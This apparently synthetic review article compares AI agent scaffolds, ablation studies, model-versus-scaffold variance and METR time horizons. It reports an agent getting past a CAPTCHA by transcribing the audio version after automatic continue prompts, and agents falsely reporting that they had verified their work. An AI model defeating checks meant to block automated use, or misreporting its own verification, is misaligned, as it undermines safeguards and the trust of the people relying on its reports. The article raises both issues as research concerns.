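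Less autonomy can therefore improve results, but it did not do so reliably. The other compulsory protocol had the lowest mean of all five conditions, even though 91% of its attempts cited evidence. Paper adaptation's best score was clearly better than the open prompt's, but its mean was only 0.3 points better, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The agent always chose the strategy under both protocols, unlike in a full script such as Agentless. Each protocol also combined several requirements, so Kang and colleagues do not attribute the effects to any one of them.

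Recent models seem to need little help with the order of routine steps. In more than 500 attempts, Kang and colleagues saw fewer than ten crashes caused by the agent. More often, the agent failed to abandon an approach that was working moderately well. A compulsory protocol can force it to switch, but whether that helps depends on how good the alternatives are and how well the model adapts them.

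### Reflection and checking

Reflexion (2023) introduced a popular form of self-criticism. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold includes the note in the context for the next attempt. The method works best with outside evidence of failure, such as test output. Without it, the model has no new information when it reviews its answer. Li and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) for the finding that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable.

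A scaffold can avoid this problem by running a check itself. When a model tries to finish, Mingbird blocks it if the model has done no work, a test fails, the files don't match the model's summary, or the plan is incomplete. Wang and Huang tested these checks on 18 new tasks with a two-billion-parameter model, running each task three times in each condition. The mean score was 0.861 with everything on, 0.755 without the four checks, and 0.710 without the checks or the to-do reminder. The total difference was 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Among these studies, this is the best-controlled estimate of the effect of a single group of parts, although Wang and Huang were testing their own scaffold on tasks they had written.

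They also tried to get the same benefit from a prompt sentence telling the model to re-read the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. Adding it left Mingbird's lead over three other scaffolds about the same. This does not directly compare the sentence with the checks, because the other scaffolds differ from Mingbird in many ways. A better comparison is the 0.710 condition, in which Mingbird still showed the model the task text again before it finished but no longer prevented it from stopping.

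Small models may need such checks most, because they often stop early. With the two-billion-parameter model, 31 of 54 runs in the three other scaffolds scored zero, and 53 of the 54 ended within two minutes, though the model had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird scored 0.55 higher than the best of these scaffolds with that model, and 0.05 to 0.13 higher with three larger models. However, Wang and Huang ran the ablation only on the smallest model, and the models came from different families, so these figures do not show how the value of the checks changes with model size.

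Stronger models still misjudge whether they have finished. Li and colleagues examined 45 Terminal-Bench tasks that Kimi failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. openJiuwen prompts the model to re-check its work before stopping. This led to extra testing but did not decide the outcome in any pair of runs that Li and colleagues read.

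One task was to design an 8-bit game console whose video output exactly matched a reference image. The agent did not have the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare with. After repairs had removed most of the mismatch, it compared frame 40 of the design with frame 60 of its model, found no difference and reported a perfect match. When openJiuwen prompted the agent to check again, it spent seven more turns on the same comparison. 123 of the 61,440 pixels were still wrong. With a third scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed.

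A model needs much the same judgement to re-check its work as to do the task, while it needs almost none if the scaffold runs a test. Stronger models are less likely to forget a file, but they still need an outside standard to check their work against when the task does not provide one. Someone has to write that standard, and for open-ended work it may be as hard to specify as the result.

### Who starts a repair

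When an agent recovers from an error, the model may have started the repair unprompted, or the scaffold may have prompted the repair or carried it out for the model. Li and colleagues labelled 192 responses to failures in ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, which covered five leading models in OpenHands and PI. The models started 180 of the responses (94%) unprompted. In 133 cases the response was a diagnosis or a targeted repair, and 116 of these fixed the problem. Only 11 responses were simple repetition. These models rarely need a scaffold to prompt them to deal with an error, provided that the scaffold reports the error clearly.

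Some prompts did help, such as the one openJiuwen uses when a reply is cut off at its length limit. PI ends the run at that point, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them later scored above zero. The prompt was decisive in two of six pairs of Kimi runs in openJiuwen and PI. It lets the model resume a reply that the scaffold had cut off, so it adds little reasoning of its own.

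A prompt can also make a model continue after it has stopped. On one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and stopped with a request for the user to complete it. This happened in openJiuwen, PI and DeepSeek Harness. In PI and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent a message to continue the original task, and then sent it again. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and completed the task for full marks.

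In this case the scaffold changed the model's behaviour without any argument or deceptive role. The message appeared on nine of GPT-6 Astra's 120 tasks in that benchmark, but it changed the outcome relative to both other scaffolds only on this one. One run can't show how often such prompts override a model's decision to stop, but it does show that the less desirable behaviour can score higher. Li and colleagues warn that developers who train models on the highest-scoring runs could teach them to defeat such tests. They suggest giving agents an explicit way to report that a step needs a person.

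### Delegation to several agents

A main agent can give parts of a task to helper agents, each with its own context. This should help most when the parts are independent and the main agent can combine or check the results. MAKER's separate calls for each move in the Towers of Hanoi met these conditions, but its designers had already divided the task. A general agent has to decide for itself what to delegate and what information to give each helper. In 2023, AutoGPT failed to pass on search results that its helpers needed.

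Small models may not trigger delegation at all. Mingbird starts helpers only when the plan has at least four unfinished items, two of them suitable for delegation. Wang and Huang gave a two-billion-parameter model six documents to summarise separately, an easy task to divide. The model wrote a short, generic plan each time, so Mingbird never started a helper in six runs. The average score was 0.69 with delegation disabled and 0.29 with it enabled, another large difference that the part being tested could not have caused.

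Delegation can also use a lot of tokens and time. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, goose, an open-source agent from the company Block, used about 4.85 million input tokens per task, compared with 60,000 to 400,000 for the other scaffolds. Wang and Huang traced the excess to helper agents that ran inside one another's loops. Each task took between 40 and 113 minutes, and they postponed that part of the comparison.

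People often expect several agents to outperform one only on harder tasks. GAIA is a set of questions that require research and tool use. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) hypothesized that a scaffold with several agents would beat a single ReAct loop at GAIA's second level of difficulty but not at the first. Such a comparison does not isolate the effect of delegation, because the scaffolds also differ in their prompts and control flow. It should also give the single agent as many tokens as the group, since repeated sampling alone can raise a model's score.

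Delegation requires more reasoning from the model than any other scaffold part, unless a programmer divides the work. A stronger model can divide the work better but has less need to, because it can keep more of the task in one context and fix more of its own errors. Using several agents then makes sense when parts of the work are independent and can run in parallel, and when the main agent can easily check the results.

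### Adding parts over successive versions

If each part added to a scaffold helped, later versions should perform better with the same model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested this on 35 releases of Qwen Code. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, themselves so that it could not change.

The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 23% to 39% with no significant trend. One of the earliest releases had the best result. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The standing instructions and tool descriptions grew about 8% longer, and the agent took 18% more turns. The scaffold resends the whole history on each turn, so these two increases compound.

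Some updates did coincide with higher scores. Between versions 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, the share of solved tasks rose from 27% to 34%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that a five-line change to the model's token-sampling settings may have contributed. That is possible, but repeated runs of the same release gave different results on 12.3% of tasks. The difference between two releases therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from chance alone, so one 7-point jump among 34 updates is not surprising.

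The flat trend has other possible explanations. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which may have lowered the scores of later releases because they took more turns. The developers may also have been adapting the scaffold to models newer than the one tested, or adding features that do not affect bug fixing. On this evidence, the parts the developers added over these months are not needed to get the most from this model on short repairs, but the study is weaker evidence about longer or more varied work.

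Wang and Huang ran three versions of Mingbird on nine tasks, once each. With a two-billion-parameter model, the mean score fell from 0.914 in the oldest version to 0.788 in the newest. A four-billion-parameter model also did worse, mostly because of one run in which it alternated between loading two sets of instructions until it reached the step limit. The newest version has a check for repeated actions, but it counts only identical calls in a row, so the alternation kept resetting the count. They tried a broader rule but rejected it because it also interrupted agents that had good reason to consult several sets of instructions.

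## Experiments that swap the scaffold or the model

An ablation shows what one part of a scaffold adds, but a company choosing between Codex and Claude Code gets each as a whole. To compare the effect of a whole scaffold with the effect of the model, researchers use a crossed design, running each of several models in each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. They can then see how scores change when only the scaffold or only the model differs.

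Most leaderboards do not let readers separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran most Claude models in Claude Code and most GPT models in Codex for their main results. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the programming tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, but either model might have done better or worse in another scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is public. It cites a model whose score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% when only the scaffold changed.

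Studies that try to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model report very different figures, but the figures measure different things. One study finds that the best scaffold is worth about as much as the best model, and another finds scaffold effects of up to 28 percentage points. A medical study attributes 12% of the variation in scores to the scaffold, while a crossed experiment by Dan and colleagues attributes 0.3% to it. These two percentages are fairly close when put on the same scale.

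### Dividing the variation among model, scaffold and chance

The calculation starts from the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on repeat $\sigma$ as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average across all scaffolds minus $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is the scaffold's average across all models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the part of a model-scaffold pair's average score that $\mu$ and these two effects don't account for. The term $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one repeat and the pair's average, which is due to chance. If every model runs in every scaffold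 equally often, the squares of the four terms other than $\mu$, summed over all runs, add up to the total variation, so each term has a percentage share.

Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, and consider two invented sets of scores.

| | Scaffold 1, no interaction | Scaffold 2, no interaction | Scaffold 1, interaction | Scaffold 2, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
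| Model B | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

In both sets the overall mean is 65, model A averages 55 and model B averages 75, so the model effects are −10 and +10. In the set without an interaction, the scaffolds average 60 and 70, so their effects are −5 and +5. Adding these effects to the mean gives every score exactly. For example, model B in scaffold 2 scores 65 + 10 + 5 = 80. Over the four scores, the squared effects sum to 400 for the model and 100 for the scaffold, or 80% and 20% of the total.

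With the interaction, both scaffolds average 65, so the scaffold effect is zero. The model still accounts for 80% of the variation, but the interaction now accounts for the other 20%. Switching scaffolds changes each model's score by ten points, even though the scaffold's own share of the variation is zero. A measure of how much the scaffold matters to someone who has already chosen a model must therefore include the interaction.

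Squaring also makes the smaller effect look even smaller. In the example without an interaction, changing the scaffold moves a score half as far as changing the model (10 points instead of 20) but accounts for only a quarter as much variance.

The shares depend even more on whether each score is an average over many tasks, as in the table, or the result of a single run. If the averages are pass rates, each run scores one or zero, and the variance across runs is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The model accounts for 0.01 of this and the scaffold for 0.0025, so their shares fall from 80% and 20% to 4.4% and 1.1%, even though the agents perform exactly as before. Chance and differences between tasks account for the rest of the variance.

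### The medical and programming studies on one scale

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in each of five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code. They ran each pairing three times on 107 tasks, for 8,025 runs in all. The tasks involved clinical calculations, long patient histories, clinical data and hospital websites. Averaged over these four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and chance for 18%.

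In their crossed experiment, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in each of three scaffolds on all 642 of their tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, PI and OpenCode, have extra tools for reading, searching and editing, and set no such limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | PI | OpenCode |
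|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues analysed individual passes and failures instead of averages. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. Because each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task only once, the remaining 65% includes both luck and the effect of some tasks suiting one model or scaffold better than another.

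Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before calculating anything, which removes the differences between tasks and most of the random variation. The fairest comparison also excludes both from the programming study and divides up only the variation that remains.

| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, as published | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, without task and remainder | 80% | 9% | 11% |
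| *MedicalHarness*, as published | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| *MedicalHarness*, without chance | 71% | 15% | 15% |

The scaffold's share was forty times as large in one study as in the other, but is now less than twice as large. Taking square roots converts the shares back into distances. In the medical study, changing only the scaffold moved a score roughly 0.6 times as far as changing only the model. In the programming study, the figure was just under 0.5. Both figures are approximate because the published medical shares are averages over four kinds of task and the programming study had no repeats.

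The choice of models can also reverse the result. On questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models when they used all five models, but 1.45 times when they used only the three in their main results. The scaffold therefore appears to matter more than the model in the smaller set and less in the full one. Neither result can be generalized, because the size of each effect depends on the range of models and scaffolds tested. Including a very weak model alongside an excellent one will produce a large model effect, and a broken scaffold will likewise produce a large scaffold effect.

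### How a scaffold loses points

In the medical study, much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues checked this on the calculations and the patient histories. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of ten comparisons, but the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by as much as 0.54. With the model Qwen3.6-35B, the scaffold ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced something to grade.

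A scaffold effect of this kind is weak evidence of how well the model reasons. *When Agents Fail* (2026), another study that crosses models with scaffolds, therefore records how each run proceeded in addition to its score, because a run may solve the task despite execution problems or fail without any.

In the programming study, PI and OpenCode used one copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, and the grader used another. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed, so the runs counted as failures.

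Scaffolds that produce similar accuracy can differ in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, though its accuracy was nearly the same in both. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds, so the scaffold's effect on token use depended on the model.

### The best scaffold and the best model on Terminal-Bench

*How good is your harness?*, an ICML 2026 paper, estimates separate effects for models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It concludes that choosing the best scaffold improves performance about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Claw-SWE-Bench, a controlled study of software repair, had a similar result. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that the study's scores varied by 27.4 points with the choice of scaffold and 29.4 points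 with the choice of model when the prompt, budget, workspace and grading stayed the same.

These results describe the best available choice, while a variance share describes typical differences across all the choices. Terminal-Bench has a public leaderboard, so its best scaffold is the highest-scoring of many, often tuned for that kind of task. The top score is likely to rise with the number of entries, partly through real improvement and partly through luck.

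The leaderboard shows large score differences between scaffolds running the same model. Guo and colleagues examined 20 models that each appeared in at least three scaffolds and found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Changing the model also made a large difference. In the scaffold Terminus 2, scores rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 54.0% with GPT-5.2 and 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

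Leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment, however, because developers may use different prompts, versions and budgets. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a method for improving scaffolds automatically, reports that its researchers could not reproduce the top score for Claude Opus 4.6 (81.8%, in a scaffold called ForgeCode) from the public code. Many of the smaller differences are due to chance. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compared agents ranked next to each other and found that the difference was essentially noise in 24 of 25 pairs.

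Time limits explain some of the larger differences between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and used a repaired version to compare scaffolds with the same OpenAI model. Moving from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered the score by up to 29.9 points, but allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the model could evidently do the work in either scaffold, given long enough. Guo and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time on 20.7% of its attempts in Terminus 2 and on 8.1% in Mux, another scaffold. Such a difference matters to anyone who uses an agent under a deadline, but it does not show that the slower scaffold makes the model less able.

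### The 28-point gap on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* has the advantage that its author, the independent researcher Jason Starace, published the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The study tested each of five models with three scaffolds on 139 of GAIA's research questions, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another gave the model separate roles as planner, actor and rater, and the third made it write a complete plan before using any tools.

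The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. However, a fault in Anthropic's service ended many of the Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point gap leaves these runs out, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Leaving them out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with planning. But the fault occurred when the agent fetched web pages, so the remaining runs may include a larger share of questions that need little fetching, which are probably easier.

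The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the planning scaffolds had almost the same advantage over ReAct for Opus (1.20 and 1.29 on the log-odds scale). They organised the work quite differently but had the same tools, so the tools could account for much of the gap. On the harder questions, ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 in the planning scaffolds, perhaps just because browsing takes more calls than searching.

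Chance alone will also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, because that gap can never be negative. Small gaps, such as GPT-5.5's 4 points on the easier questions, are therefore weak evidence that the scaffold has an effect.

The evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model is stronger. Starace rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds affected all five models equally, whichever runs were included. With the faulty runs left out, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on the harder questions by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models. Its advantage was 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 points for GPT-5.5, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Starace had predicted that this scaffold would win on the harder questions, but the prediction held only for the Claude models.

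### Which models suit which scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks, it compares a specialised scaffold with a general one. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published research from its code, the specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12. If the scaffolds were equally good, CORE-Agent would still do better in at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time, so the SWE-bench result is much stronger evidence. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

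On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, Claude models did better in the scaffold Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. As in the invented example, the better scaffold depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues also use this benchmark to show how much scaffolds affect cost. They compare GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which cost $1,577 for nearly the same accuracy. But the model and the scaffold both changed, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference in cost came from each.

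They also had models reason more before each reply, while keeping the scaffold the same. Accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 cases. The paper's abstract describes more reasoning as "reducing accuracy" in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 cases include ties. The high setting for the Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not extend to models that reason at much greater length. It does show that a model setting can interact with the scaffold and task as much as a change of model can.

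In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the same leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. But they were studying value for money, so they first accounted for the benchmark and the cost of each run, then compared how much adding the scaffold or the model improved the prediction of accuracy. Better models usually cost more, so accounting for cost had already captured some of the model's contribution. Most scaffolds also appeared on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues tried to allow for this, and they call the analysis a first pass.

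In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years of ordinary progress, because they had earlier estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year. The figure depends on the baseline they chose, a general scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

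Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked on GAIA. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order in the general scaffold and a specialised one, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, which found that scores changed between scaffolds but rankings were stable. Rankings are probably most stable when the models differ a lot in ability, for the same reason that the choice of model then accounts for a large share of the variance in scores.

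### Scaffolds from the model's own developer

Model rankings changed most on CORE-Bench Hard, between the CORE-Agent and Claude Code scaffolds. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, and the models that did best in one scaffold tended not to do best in the other. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to fit the model, an advantage outside developers could not easily copy. They say their data cannot show whether this happens.

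Any advantage a model gets from its developer's own scaffold is not general. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons (roughly, the length of task they complete half the time) with those in its own scaffolds, which it had not tuned for either company's models. To see how far chance could explain the differences, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code outperformed METR's ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. Codex outperformed Triframe, a scaffold that compares several proposed actions before each step, in only 14.5%.

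Some of the failures may have happened because developers usually run Codex and Claude Code with a person watching, while METR's agents had to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which hardly changed the result. In METR's preliminary measurements, the better scaffold also depended on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe.

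The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard is just as inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Claude Code (58.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI (59.4%), but GPT-5 had its highest in Codex (49.6%). Whether a developer's own scaffold is a good choice therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

A better model might need less help, since it can plan, check its work and recover from errors without a scaffold to prompt it. Public results on SWE-bench Verified, which Guo and colleagues collected, seem to support this.

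| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7% (Anthropic's own) | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (Anthropic's own) | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's own) | 4.1 |

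The pattern is less clear than it looks. The lowest entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 20 June 2024, while the others, where the survey specifies a version, are for a later one from October. Without the June entry, the gap is only 4.6 points, about the same as for Opus 4.5. The number of scaffolds also varies from row to row, and a model run in more scaffolds will tend to have a wider gap.

The last three rows are more informative because they all compare mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of code, with Anthropic's own scaffold. The gap shrinks from 10.9 points to 4.1. Scores near 100% have less room to differ, but the gap also shrinks when measured in odds. The odds of success were 1.57 times as high in Anthropic's scaffold as in mini-SWE-agent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1.28 times as high for Opus 4.5. But the reasoning settings varied, and Anthropic could change its own scaffold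 between models. Dan and colleagues also note that it is hard to rule out that newer models saw SWE-bench's older issues in training. If they did, they could repeat a remembered fix with little help from the scaffold.

In the crossed experiment, the choice of scaffold affected the weakest model's score the most. Inkling's best and worst scores were 7.5 points apart, compared with 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 0.9 for GLM-5.3. However, the stronger models had less room to improve, and OpenCode reduced Kimi K3's failures by nearly the same proportion as Inkling's. Inkling failed 15.9% of the tasks in PI and 8.4% in OpenCode, a reduction of 47%, while Kimi K3 failed 4.0% and 2.3%, a reduction of about 42%.

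Terminal-Bench 2.0 was harder for the same generation of models, and scores varied widely between scaffolds even for strong models. The range was 13.7 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same leaderboard, however, Codex's lead over Terminus 2 narrowed from 14.4 points with GPT-5 to 8.9 with GPT-5.2. Both patterns can hold at once, because a better model may reduce the advantage of one existing scaffold over another while developers build new scaffolds that make better use of it. Even this is uncertain, because the 29.9-point gap in *Benchmarks as Software* was between the same two scaffolds.

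Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, this held on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder ones, where they were 26, 22 and 28. Starace therefore warns that the gap between a model's performance in a poor scaffold and in a good one may not shrink as models improve. The 28-point gap has the problems already described. If the faulty runs count as failures, the gaps on the harder questions become 20, 10 and 14, which is still not a steady decline.

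The most likely explanation is that a scaffold makes the most difference on tasks that a model can sometimes do. It adds little when the model almost always succeeds, and it cannot make the model succeed at tasks far beyond its ability. As models improve, more tasks become routine, so the gap between scaffolds on any fixed benchmark should eventually close. People then give the models harder tasks, where the choice of scaffold can matter as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that future models will build whatever tools they need as they go, making elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. They think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are or become more so, but acknowledge that their data cover too short a period to show a trend.

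## Timed task tests and records of real work

A pass rate can rank agents on a set of tasks, but it does not measure how much work those tasks involve. METR's time horizon rates an agent by how long tasks take a skilled person. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Both measures depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

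METR's page of current values, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the number measures the difficulty of a task, although people often take it to mean how long an agent can run on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

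METR's original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, 66 are single steps of software work that take one to 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A program can score every task. METR also chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

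METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, by trying it on a small development set and fixing spurious failures. The agent attempts each task in a larger test set six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that needed a larger budget. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

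$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $P(t) = 0.8$.

### The slope for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two figures determine the curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so $(289/27)^k = 4$, which gives $k \approx 0.585$. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by $2^{-0.585}$, or about two-thirds.

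| Human time for the task | Success predicted by the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

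This is a very flat curve. The half-life model, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the curve is flat because the agent is reliable on some tasks and not on others, rather than erratic at everything. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks an agent can do may therefore be able to rely on it for tasks well beyond its 80% horizon.

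A flat curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in success. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50% on tasks of nearly five hours, with the same slope, its horizon would have doubled. Swapping scaffolds changed scores by ten points or more in several of the experiments described earlier, so a better scaffold could look like several months of progress in models.

### From one hour to a working week

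In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the original. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others.

With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6, although the models themselves had not changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It then corrected a statistical mistake in March, which changed the horizons again.

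The table gives METR's January values for models up to Opus 4.5. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
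| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The most recent acceleration is the least certain. As Lee explains, METR can set an upper limit on an agent's ability only if the agent fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

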